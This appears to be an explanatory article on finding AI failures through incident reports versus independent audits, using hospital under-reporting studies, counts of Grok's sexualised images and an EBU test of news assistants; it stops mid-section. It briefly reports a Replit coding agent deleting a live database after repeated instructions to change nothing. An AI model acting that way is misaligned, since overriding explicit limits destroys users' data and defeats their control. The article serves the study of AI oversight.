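# Independent Assurance of AI Systems Compared with Incident Reporting

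## What an incident report shows and what an outside examination shows

Incident reporting and independent assurance are two ways of finding out how an AI system fails. In incident reporting, people who come across a failure tell the company that runs the system, a regulator, or the editors of a public database. In independent assurance, an outside party examines the system, whether or not anyone has complained. Airlines and hospitals have long used incident reporting, and the yearly audit of a company's accounts is a familiar example of independent assurance. Organisations that build or run AI systems rely mostly on incident reports.

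### The terms

Take a pharmacy chain whose website has a chatbot for questions about medicines. A customer asks whether she can take a cold remedy with her usual painkiller. The chatbot answers yes, although both contain paracetamol and the two doses together are too much. That is an *incident*: an event in which an AI system caused harm, or could have. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide incidents into harm events and near misses. If the customer ends up in hospital, it is a harm event. If the pharmacist at the till sees the two boxes and takes one back, it is a near miss. (No definition has won general acceptance, and some writers leave near misses out.)

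Wei and Heim use a separate word, "issue", for a flaw that has not yet led to any event. The chatbot would give the same wrong answer to anyone who asked. On a day when nobody asks, there is nothing to report, and only someone who looks for the flaw will find it.

The *internal incident channel* is how staff, users or monitoring software report problems to the organisation. It might be a "report this answer" button, a form that pharmacists send to head office, or a program that flags replies containing certain words.

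An *evaluation* is a test of how a model or system behaves on chosen inputs. For example, a pharmacist might mark a system's answers to 500 prepared questions about medicines. An *audit* is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. An accountant conducts an audit when she checks a firm's books against the accounting rules and signs an opinion, as does an examiner who checks whether the pharmacy chain reviews complaints as fast as its own policy requires. *Independent assurance* is a conclusion that others can rely on, reached by an outside party from evidence it has examined itself. A house survey is an example, because the surveyor inspects the house herself and both the buyer and the bank act on her report.

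Writers use "evaluation" and "verification" in different ways. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies "evaluation" to organisations as well as models, and uses "verification" for checking whether one particular claim is true.

The *output distribution* is everything a system produces in use, with each kind of output weighted by how often it occurs. The failure rate is the share of outputs that are failures, and it depends heavily on which outputs are counted. Suppose one chatbot reply in 50 is about combining medicines, and only those replies ever go wrong. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 across all replies is then 1 in 200 among replies about combining medicines. The 500 prepared questions give a third rate, which matches neither of these unless the questions resemble what customers ask, in the same proportions.

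### A wrong answer on its way to head office

The wrong answer about paracetamol looks just like the right ones, and it can be reported only if someone notices it. The customer is badly placed to catch the mistake because she asked about something she did not know, and monitoring software flags only what its programmers thought to look for. Car makers have the same problem. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the US road-safety regulator's rule for crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance software, a manufacturer may not learn of a crash in a privately owned car unless the owner gets in touch. A company whose cars send back a lot of data may report more crashes than a rival simply because it hears of more.

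Suppose the customer does feel ill two days later, but blames the cold. Somebody must recognise the harm as an AI failure, a step that *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) calls attribution. Its example of a harm that seldom passes this step is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only one refusal, so nobody identifies the pattern, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

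Even if the pharmacist works out what happened, he still has to report it, and he may wonder whether head office will ask why he sold her both boxes. In their review of other industries, Wei and Heim found that fear of exposure and reprisal is a main reason people don't report incidents, and that this fear persists even when reports are anonymous. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law kept their reports out of court proceedings. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, people also fail to report because they have never heard of the reporting system or think the event is too minor.

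The organisation that receives a report decides how to classify it, and a report filed under "customer service" is no longer treated as a safety incident. Organisations also have reasons to prefer the milder label. Wei and Heim describe how car makers, under vague rules on which documents about defects they had to hand over, told NHTSA that certain faults were not safety-related. One of them later recalled vehicles over the same faults. Similarly, where US state laws exempted encrypted data from breach notification, companies did not report thefts in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

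The last step is deciding whom to tell. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way into Dulles airport, outside Washington, and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place at night and discovered it only after landing. They reported it to United's new internal programme, and United warned all its pilots, but there was no way to warn pilots at other airlines. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* gives this as the origin of the national reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) raises a similar worry about AI developers, that outsiders can neither analyse incident reports nor hold the developer to account while the reports stay inside the company.

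### Who receives the report

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, rail, pesticides and pharmaceuticals, and identified seven dimensions along which any reporting system can vary. The table compares the pharmacy's button with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA pays for that system but asked NASA to run it, because pilots would not confide in the agency that could punish them.

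| Dimension | Options | The pharmacy's report button | NASA's aviation system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning; accountability for harm | Learning | Learning |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Customers, to the company | Pilots, controllers and other aviation staff, to an agency with no power to punish |
| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security | Whatever the customer writes | Safety |
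| How far the risk has gone | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event | Mostly answers that looked wrong | Mostly events short of an accident |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary, with limited immunity for those who report |
| Anonymity | Open; confidential; anonymous | The company may know the account | NASA strips out identities |
| What follows | Information sharing; disclosure; audit; regulatory action | The company decides | NASA publishes alerts and studies |

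The second row separates an internal channel from a report to an outside body, and most complaints stay internal. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. A regulator who relies on the public to write in will see only a small share of the complaints that companies receive.

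*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes three kinds of reports that do leave the company. Mandatory reports are those that regulations require an organisation to make, sometimes by a deadline. Voluntary reports come from people or groups that a scheme encourages to report but does not require to, such as the pilots who write to NASA. Citizen reports come from the public, journalists and watchdog groups, and they go into public catalogues such as the AI Incident Database, which is built largely from news stories. CSET argues for combining all three because each leaves gaps on its own. In US healthcare, for example, relying on voluntary reporting left incidents out and produced data that analysts could not compare.

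Incident counts can shift with the reporting rules even when reporting is mandatory. In June 2025, NHTSA amended its crash-reporting order, adding a property-damage threshold for less severe crashes of automated vehicles and dropping most duplicate reports of the same crash. According to a notice in the Federal Register, the amendment also ended monthly reports from companies with no crashes to report. Differences between the totals before and after the amendment therefore partly reflect the change in rules.

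*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system that would come closer to solving United's problem. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, would report incidents and near misses to government, independent experts and one another. Only developers that contributed reports would receive them from others.

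The bottom row of the table lists "audit" among the things that can follow a report. Independent assurance does not require a report first, and much of its value depends on that.

### The arithmetic of a report count

The steps between a failure and a report multiply:

reports = outputs × failure rate × share noticed × share of those reported

Suppose a large assistant produces 10 million outputs a day and fails once in 10,000, which makes 1,000 failures. If people notice 5% of them, or 50, and report 20% of those, the company receives 10 reports a day.

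A month later it receives 5 a day. The system may have become twice as good, but there are several other possible explanations for the drop.

| What changed | Failures a day | Share noticed | Share of those reported | Reports a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 10 |
| Half as many failures | 500 | 5% | 20% | 5 |
| Users half as willing to report | 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 5 |
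| Twice as many failures, half as much noticing and reporting | 2,000 | 2.5% | 10% | 5 |

In the last row, reports halved while failures doubled. On any single day, the drop in reports could also be due to chance. If failures occur independently, a system that averages 10 reports a day will produce 5 or fewer on about one day in 15 even when nothing has changed.

A single "share noticed" also doesn't show how the mix of reported failures can differ from the actual mix. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 failures are obvious, such as gibberish, and 900 are subtle, such as a plausible wrong dose. People notice 45 of the obvious ones and 5 of the subtle ones, which is still 5% overall, and report a fifth of each. The company then receives 9 reports of obvious failures and 1 of a subtle one. An engineer who set priorities from those reports would put obvious failures first, even though 90% of the failures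 are subtle.

Incident reporting can capture a large share of incidents. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. But an AI error such as a wrong dose in a fluent paragraph is much easier to overlook than a goose in an engine.

Mengesha and colleagues make the same point about public counts of AI incidents, which combine how readily people report, how much they use the systems, and how often each use does harm. They tried to separate these factors for cases in which US users sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database held 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures, and assuming that other companies' chatbots behaved much the same, they estimated that the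 chatbot responded in one of these ways in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of conversations in which people sought such support rose from about 4 million to 12 million over the same period.

So the number of entries rose sixfold and the number of bad conversations rose by a factor of 1.7, while the failure rate fell from about 60% to about a third. The estimate is rough. Some of the 12 entries describe safety tests or general warnings, and after accounting for the uncertainty in their estimates, Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use grew while harm per conversation fell at only 59%. Still, a reader with only the database would have misjudged the size of the problem by orders of magnitude and got the direction of the failure rate wrong. The correction also depended on what the largest chatbot company chose to publish about its own product.

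Other users of these databases have found the same biases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 paper on insuring AI systems, describes how public attention raises the number of recorded incidents, which then falls as AI becomes routine and journalists stop covering each mishap. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that databases built from media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, every record came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none was a child's own account.

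### What reports do well

A single incident report is still enough for many purposes. United's pilots needed to know that a flight could descend too early at Dulles and how that could happen, not what fraction of flights did so. The FAA similarly treats voluntary reports as a good way to find hazards and the precursors of accidents, but a poor basis for distributions or trends.

Reports are also the best evidence of why something went wrong. A flight data recorder cannot show why a pilot misread a chart, and NASA defends its reporting system on the grounds that it asks the people who were there. Similarly, the pharmacy's logs would include the chatbot's answer but not the fact that the customer had the other box in her bag. Pilots' accounts are often inaccurate, however, about facts that an instrument can record. Flight data recorders show that even senior pilots misjudge how far an aircraft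 dropped in turbulence.

Near misses make up much of what such people know. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. An organisation that examined only incidents causing injury would miss most of those it could learn from.

Incident reports can also reveal failures that no tester had imagined. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools, or of researchers showing that such incidents could happen. In 92 of these records, something failed with no attacker involved. Kumar and colleagues also examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agent security, all of which involve an attacker. An agent could pass every test and still do what a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly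 did in July 2025, when it deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions to change nothing. Kumar and colleagues state that their registry cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because it has no count of agents or tasks.

Incident reports are also faster. A customer can report a wrong answer while it is still on her screen, but an outside examiner needs a contract, access and a plan before starting.

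### What an outside examination adds

An examiner who samples from all of the chatbot's replies, not only those that drew complaints, knows how many she checked and so has a denominator for the failure rate. If she finds 3 failures in 30,000 replies, she can estimate the rate and say how uncertain the estimate is. No number of incident reports allows this. Drawing such a sample from a live system is a problem in itself. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that audit data from the organisations that deploy the systems is the most direct source of such denominators, since public databases do not contain them.

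An outside examiner can also choose where to look. Incident reports come mostly from users who notice problems and can describe them, so she might look instead at subtle failures, at customers who write in a second language, or at a model that has not been released. Testing before release can reveal problems before they cause incidents. Brundage and colleagues point to tests of unreleased models by government institutes in Britain and the United States. The testers found safety problems, which the developers addressed before release, when there were no incidents to report.

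An outside examiner, not the organisation being audited, writes the conclusion, whereas an organisation with an internal channel decides for itself what its reports mean. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons to distrust the internal arrangement even when everyone is honest: close-knit teams talk themselves out of their doubts, and a company racing to release a product presses its safety staff to approve it. Outsiders are less prone to both problems, but only to the extent that they have access and independence. Most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and public products, and a developer that grants more access can substantially influence what assessors examine, when they examine it, and what they publish.

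Advocates of each method say that it complements the other. Brundage and colleagues write that auditing does not replace internal safety practices or regulation. Wei and Heim argue for reporting partly because audits before release may not prevent every incident. Both arguments rest on how the methods are designed, and neither paper measures how much the methods overlap. Assurance could replace reporting if a well-placed examiner would find nearly everything that reporting finds and much more. But if some failures come to light only through the people they happen to, assurance can only check the reporting, by estimating how much it misses and testing whether the organisation acts on the reports it receives. Hospitals have counted the same kinds of harm by both methods.

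## How much harm reports miss: the evidence from hospitals

Hospitals keep detailed records of each patient's care and how the patient fared, so a reviewer can open the file months later, look for harm, and check whether anyone reported it. Several American studies have done this and measured the share of harm that was reported.

They count *adverse events*, meaning harm that a patient suffers because of medical care, whether or not anyone made a mistake. Examples include an infection from a catheter and bleeding caused by a blood thinner.

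### Three ways of counting at three hospitals

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times…* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three methods on the same patients. It used a random sample of 795 records from three large American teaching hospitals with well-established safety programmes. The patients were adults admitted in October 2004 who stayed more than a day.

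The first method was the hospitals' own voluntary reporting. The second was the Patient Safety Indicators, a federal agency's automated checks on the codes that hospitals assign when a patient leaves. The third was the Global Trigger Tool, which the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a patient-safety organisation, developed in 2003.

The tool is a procedure in which two or three trained reviewers, usually nurses or pharmacists, search a discharged patient's chart for "triggers". These are entries that often accompany harm, such as an order to stop a drug, an abnormal test result or a dose of an antidote. There are 53 triggers, according to *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, a review of studies that used such tools.

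A trigger is only a reason to read further. For example, if a chart shows a dose of vitamin K, which counteracts the blood thinner warfarin, the reviewer reads the notes around it. If the patient had bled, she records an adverse event and grades its severity, from temporary harm that needed treatment up to death. If the patient received vitamin K only because a blood test came back high, she moves on. A physician then reviews and signs off the findings. Most organisations have two reviewers read 10 charts each every two weeks, for at most 20 minutes a chart, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*.

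| Method | What it relies on | Adverse events found | Share of harmed patients found at one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | Reviewers reading charts | 354 | 94.9% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | Discharge codes | 35 | 5.8% |
| Voluntary reports | Staff who choose to report | 4 | 0% |

The "ten times" in the paper's title is the ratio between the first two rows. The ratio to voluntary reports is nearly 90. The last column comes from a check at one of the hospitals, where a local team read everything available about the same patients, including their care at other times. The tool found almost all the patients whom this review identified as harmed, and it raised no false alarms.

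The three counts add up to 393, the combined total, so it seems that no two methods found the same event. If so, the chart reviewers missed all four events that staff reported. Chart review found 90% of all events but missed four of the eight deaths, which appear only under the discharge codes.

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement paid for part of this study of its own tool, and every author had some tie to it. The hospitals were also unusual, but they had invested heavily in safety, so their reporting systems should have been better than most.

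Hospitals generally have their own employees review the charts, so using the tool is not in itself independent assurance. *Performance characteristics of a methodology to quantify adverse events over time* (Sharek, Parry and Goldmann, 2011) found satisfactory agreement between internal and external reviewers who used it. That suggests reviewers find the extra events mainly because they open a random set of charts and follow a fixed procedure, and that an insider who did the same would find many of them. The agreement does not show whether an insider would publish the result.

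### The Inspector General asks the hospitals

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) is a report by the Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS OIG), which works outside the hospitals it studies. The report builds on HHS OIG's earlier review of 780 randomly chosen Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Medicare is the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

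Nurses using a modified version of the trigger tool looked for signs of harm. HHS OIG also flagged patients who had returned to hospital within 30 days or whose codes showed a condition they did not have on arrival. Physicians then read the 420 flagged cases and identified 302 harm events. HHS OIG described each event to the hospital concerned and asked whether its incident reporting system had captured it. The office got answers from 189 hospitals about 293 events.

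All 189 hospitals had a reporting system. Those systems had captured 40 of the 293 events, or 14% (95% confidence interval 10% to 18%). Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The 16 unreported events included four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs.

The share varied enormously with the kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Events the reviewers found | Events the reporting systems captured |
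|---|---|---|
| Fall with injury | 5 | 5 |
| Early-stage or ungraded pressure ulcer | 19 | 5 |
| Delirium or confusion related to medication | 29 | 7 |
| Low blood sugar related to medication | 17 | 2 |
| Too much intravenous fluid | 24 | 0 |

A fall happens at one moment and is easier for ward staff to recognise than excess fluid, which builds up over hours or days, often across several shifts, in a patient who was already ill. Administrators told HHS OIG they worried that under-reporting shifted resources towards falls and away from slower harms such as blood clots.

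### Why nobody filed a report

About two years after the events, HHS OIG asked administrators why staff had not reported them. Staff might have given different reasons from the administrators, including fear of blame.

For 62% of all events, the administrators said staff probably had not thought there was anything to report, because nobody had made a visible error or because the harm was a known side effect, was minor, or happened often. Staff reported only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, which are a common cause of harm. In 5% of cases, the symptoms appeared only after the patient had gone home.

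Another 25% of events were of kinds that staff usually reported, but they had not reported these. Administrators suspected that staff either were short of time or assumed a colleague would report them.

The two groups need different remedies. A shorter form, a reminder or a promise of anonymity could help with the 25%. If staff had reported all of those events, the hospitals would have captured 38% instead of 14%, and most harm would still have gone unreported. The Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, reaches a similar view. It finds that fear and inconvenience explain some of the non-reporting, but that far more often staff do not see the harm or do not recognise it as reportable.

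HHS OIG recommended a national list of potentially reportable events. Such a list might lead a nurse to report a catheter infection that she regards as routine, but it would do much less to get harm reported when nobody connects it with the care.

Outside inspectors had not caught the problem either. Nearly all the hospitals in the sample were accredited by one of three private bodies, whose inspectors visit periodically to check that hospitals follow Medicare's rules, including one that requires them to track adverse events. Officials at those bodies told HHS OIG that inspectors looked at how hospitals used the information they collected, but did not investigate how they collected it unless something else pointed to a problem. A hospital could therefore pass with a system that captured one event in seven.

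### The follow-up ten years on

HHS OIG repeated the exercise in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, using 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Reviewers found 299 harm events, and hospitals answered questions about 266 of them. Hospitals had missed 49% of the events and captured 35%, and the status of the other 16% was unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

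In 2012 the share missed was much higher, at 86%, but the earlier study asked only about incident reporting systems, while the later one also counted "other surveillance systems". Fierce Healthcare reported that medical record reviews had flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring had flagged 40%. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from hospitals looking for harm themselves, so it is weak evidence that staff had become better at reporting it.

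The reasons for missing events had hardly changed. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* reports that staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, could not distinguish 20% from the patient's underlying disease, and said it was not standard practice to record 16%. Hospitals accepted that only 8% were events their systems should have caught.

Eight per cent of the missed events is about 10, so the hospitals caught about 90% of the events that counted as harm by their own standards (94 of roughly 104). An organisation that decides for itself what counts as harm can record nearly everything it counts and still miss half of what an outside reviewer finds.

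Legal reporting requirements had the same problem. Federal programmes or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body, and hospitals reported 5, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). One hospital did not report a gut infection because staff believed the patient already had it on arrival, but the reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission.

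Hospitals did not always act on the events they captured. HHS OIG had enough information to determine what happened after 48 of these events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48, and 11 of those investigations led to an improvement such as staff training, Fierce Healthcare reported.

### How far to trust the reviewers

Some critics think the reviewers' definition of harm is too broad. RACmonitor's *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?* gives the example of a stroke patient who could not swallow. Staff fitted a feeding tube, the standard treatment, and the patient developed pneumonia after inhaling fluid. HHS OIG counted that as harm, but a nurse who did not report it may have disagreed that it was.

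The objection has some force. HHS OIG's own physicians judged that better care could have prevented only 43% of the harm events in the 2018 sample, and the 90% figure above shows how much of the gap depends on definitions. But the objection doesn't explain why staff reported only 2 of 18 deaths and permanent disabilities in the earlier study, or why they didn't report the 25% of events that administrators expected them to report. In the 2012 study, staff reported little more than a third of events even among the kinds of harm that administrators thought reportable.

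Reviewers also disagree with one another. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a systematic review in which reviewers using the Global Trigger Tool agreed 83% to 94% of the time. Much of that agreement is easy, because most charts contain no harm and two reviewers who guessed "no harm" every time would agree perfectly. Statisticians therefore use Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

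kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement between reviewers, measured by kappa, averaged 0.65 across the studies, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For example, if two reviewers agree on 90% of charts and chance alone would give 70%, kappa is 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.67. This level of agreement is good enough to show that staff reports miss most harm, but it is a shakier basis for ranking two hospitals with similar rates, particularly if different reviewers read the charts. Published estimates of how many inpatients suffer adverse events range from 3% to 40%, according to *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records*.

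Chart reviewers also miss harm that nobody wrote down. Classen and colleagues call their total a probable minimum because studies in which researchers watch care as it happens find more harm than chart reviews do. The true capture rate is therefore probably even lower.

Counting adverse events also does not explain them. Classen and colleagues did not try to judge which of their 393 events were preventable. The administrators in the 2012 study knew that incident reports were a poor measure of how often harm occurred, but kept relying on them because the people involved could describe the circumstances. Even so, only 10 of the 19 complete report forms that HHS OIG obtained recorded whether any factor had contributed to the event.

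### From charts to logs

An AI system's log can be a more complete record than a hospital chart. Busy staff chart only what they think is worth writing down, but a log can hold every word the system produced, provided that the operator keeps it and lets the reviewer see it. A reviewer could also check a random sample of conversations for triggers, such as a customer who asks the same question twice or replies "that can't be right", or an AI agent that undoes its own last step. Each would be a reason to read further, as vitamin K is in a hospital chart.

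The main reason harm goes unreported in hospitals, that people don't recognize it, probably applies to AI systems too. Like a nurse who mistakes excess fluid for a symptom of the disease, the pharmacy's customer did not know that anything was wrong, so a more prominent "report this answer" button would not have helped her.

The 14% figure does not apply to AI systems. Hospital staff have medical training and watch the same patient for days, while a chatbot user often has to judge a single answer alone. Users therefore probably report a smaller share of failures, but the hospital studies cannot show how much smaller. Harm in hospitals is also common enough that a small sample includes many cases. But if a chatbot fails once in 10,000 replies, a random sample of 795 replies has a more than 90% chance of containing no failures.

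The biggest difference is that a hospital chart continues to record what happens to the patient. It shows the antidote, the abnormal blood test and sometimes the return to hospital, and the trigger tool depends on those entries. A chatbot's log usually stops at the last message, so the pharmacy could not learn from it whether the customer took both medicines or what happened to her afterwards. In the 2012 hospital study, symptoms that appeared only after discharge accounted for 5% of events, whereas almost all the harm from a chatbot comes after the conversation has ended.

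A reviewer who knows enough about medicines can therefore count the wrong answers in a log, but not the resulting injuries. To count the injuries, someone would have to contact customers afterwards or match the log against other organisations' records, such as hospital admissions. AI agents are a partial exception, because some of the damage they do happens inside the software they control. If an agent deletes a database, the deletion can appear in the same log as the instruction that led to it.

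## Sampling a live system's outputs: Grok's images and assistants' news answers

Unlike the hospital inspectors, who could open patients' charts, people outside an AI company can rarely open its logs. They can instead collect any outputs the system posts in public or, if it answers anyone who writes to it, ask it questions and mark the answers. Private conversations are the hardest to reach because only the company holds them, so outsiders mostly have to take its word for what they contain.

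### Grok's public images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. X users can tag Grok under anyone's post, and it replies publicly. In December 2025 xAI let Grok edit images, and users began asking it to undress the people in other users' photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

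Complaints were a poor guide to how many of these images were abusive. A woman can report an image only if she knows about it, and reporting it may achieve little. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which X removed none of the images that researchers reported as non-consensual nudity within three weeks, but promptly removed those they reported for copyright infringement.

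Because Grok's images were public, outsiders could count them without waiting for complaints. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, examined a random sample. Results from a random sample apply only to the list it was drawn from, called the *sampling frame*. CCDH's frame was the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly on X, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). Grok posted them between 29 December and 8 January.

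CCDH sampled 20,000 images and used an AI tool to classify them. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids.

Another draw of 20,000 images would have given slightly different counts. The usual measure of that luck is the 95% margin of error. If CCDH had repeated the draw many times, about 95% of the results would have fallen within this distance of the true share:

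margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share found and n is the number of images sampled. The margins below are calculated from CCDH's counts, reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

| | Sexualised images | Sexualised images that appear to show children |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the sample | 12,995 | 101 |
| Share of the sample | 65.0% | 0.5% |
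| Margin of error | ±0.7 percentage points | ±0.1 percentage points |
| CCDH's estimated total | 3,002,712 | 23,338 |
| Range allowing for sampling error | 2.97 to 3.03 million | 18,800 to 27,900 |

The estimate for children is uncertain by about 19% either way, compared with about 1% for all sexualised images, because CCDH found only 101 images of children. For anything uncommon, the relative margin of error is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number found, so CCDH would have needed about 400 such images, and a sample of about 80,000, to halve it. The total number of images sampled from hardly affects the margins, which would have been almost the same for a sample of 20,000 from 46 million images.

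These ranges cover only sampling error, which was probably the smallest source of error. Conger's team used two AI models to look for sexualised images of women among 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were of this kind. CCDH's figure is 24 percentage points higher, and sampling error explains less than one point of that gap. The two counts covered slightly different days, but the bigger differences are probably that CCDH included men and children and that Conger's team aimed for a low estimate.

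CCDH's figure also doesn't show whether the people pictured consented. According to Engadget, CCDH did not take users' prompts into account, so the three million could include pictures that people requested of themselves and pictures of people who do not exist. The AI tool could also have mislabelled images, and judging from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19 is partly guesswork. A CCDH spokesperson, quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, described the sample as manually reviewed.

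AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, had already published its own analysis, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). It also covered 20,000 images, which Grok had made from 25 December to 1 January. Google's Gemini model classified 53% of them as showing people in minimal attire. But Bouchaud took images that were publicly available on 2 January and called the collection "not exhaustive". Nobody can tell which images were more likely to be included, so a margin of error from the formula would mean little. Bouchaud also checked 100 images by hand and found the same proportions, but a check of that size can confirm a figure near 50% only to within about 10 percentage points.

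Gemini judged that 2% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed someone aged 18 or under, in any kind of clothing. Bouchaud checked those images by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. CCDH's share was three times as high, perhaps because most of Bouchaud's dates came before the surge or because CCDH used a broader definition.

AI Forensics later repeated its measurement and found that the share of images showing minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January (*AI-generated Image Abuse*, 2026). This is better evidence of a change than any comparison between CCDH and the Times, because the same group measured the same thing both times.

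X restricted Grok's image generation to paying subscribers around 9 January, and in mid-January it said it had stopped Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. X and xAI did not respond to the New York Times about the estimates. When the news agency AFP asked xAI about CCDH's findings, it received an automated email reading "Legacy Media Lies", according to SpaceDaily. xAI and X hold the images and the requests, so they could have produced a much better count than any outsider.

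### A sample that X would not provide

Researchers cannot always access a system's outputs, even when they are public. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research into AI-generated sexual images on the platform by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems. Fontana's team at Delft University of Technology applied for data in late 2025 under a European law that lets researchers request public data from large platforms, but X declined.

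The Delft researchers therefore set up ten accounts on X. From 19 February to 27 March 2026, they used these accounts to check Grok's page of replies at random times, saving about 20 of the latest conversations each time. The researchers acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules. They collected 2 million conversations, and Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them.

Sampling at random times gave conversations from busy periods a lower chance of being included than those from quiet ones, because twenty conversations might be everything Grok posted in a quiet minute but only a small part of what it posted in a busy one. If abuse was more common in the evenings, when more people were online, the sample would understate it.

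The team also used a much narrower definition than CCDH, counting only conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied. An AI model flagged 2,643 candidates. A researcher reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations whose images the team could still retrieve. The rate is 2.94% without the 57 confirmed cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

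The gap between 2.94% and 3.05% is not a margin of error. The formula for a margin of error gives about 0.15 points, but it assumes that each conversation was sampled independently, and many came from the same people. Nine users accounted for 20% of the confirmed cases. Without those nine users, the rate would have been about 2.4%.

Missing images could affect the rate even more. In 1,436 conversations the image was no longer available, possibly because the user or X had deleted it, and abusive images seem more likely than others to disappear. If all the missing images were abusive, the rate would be 5.8%.

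These definitions are too different to support the conclusion that abuse fell from 65% in January to 3% by March. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before X's restrictions and say they cannot tell whether the rate rose or fell.

The sample included people who would probably never file a report. The model classed 23% of the people in the images as private individuals, who are less likely than celebrities to have fans or staff who notice a fake. That share is rough because the model identified people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time.

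### News questions put to four assistants

Most assistants do not post their answers in public, but an assessor can ask them questions as any user would. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, did this with the BBC for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

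The organisers chose 30 questions based on real audience searches, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?". Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to the free version of each assistant, starting a new chat every time. Each broadcaster also asked the assistant to use its own reporting where possible. This produced 2,709 answers for journalists to mark.

The 271 journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer. They rated the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer clearly separated opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions to the broadcaster's reporting. For each criterion, they could record no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

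| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
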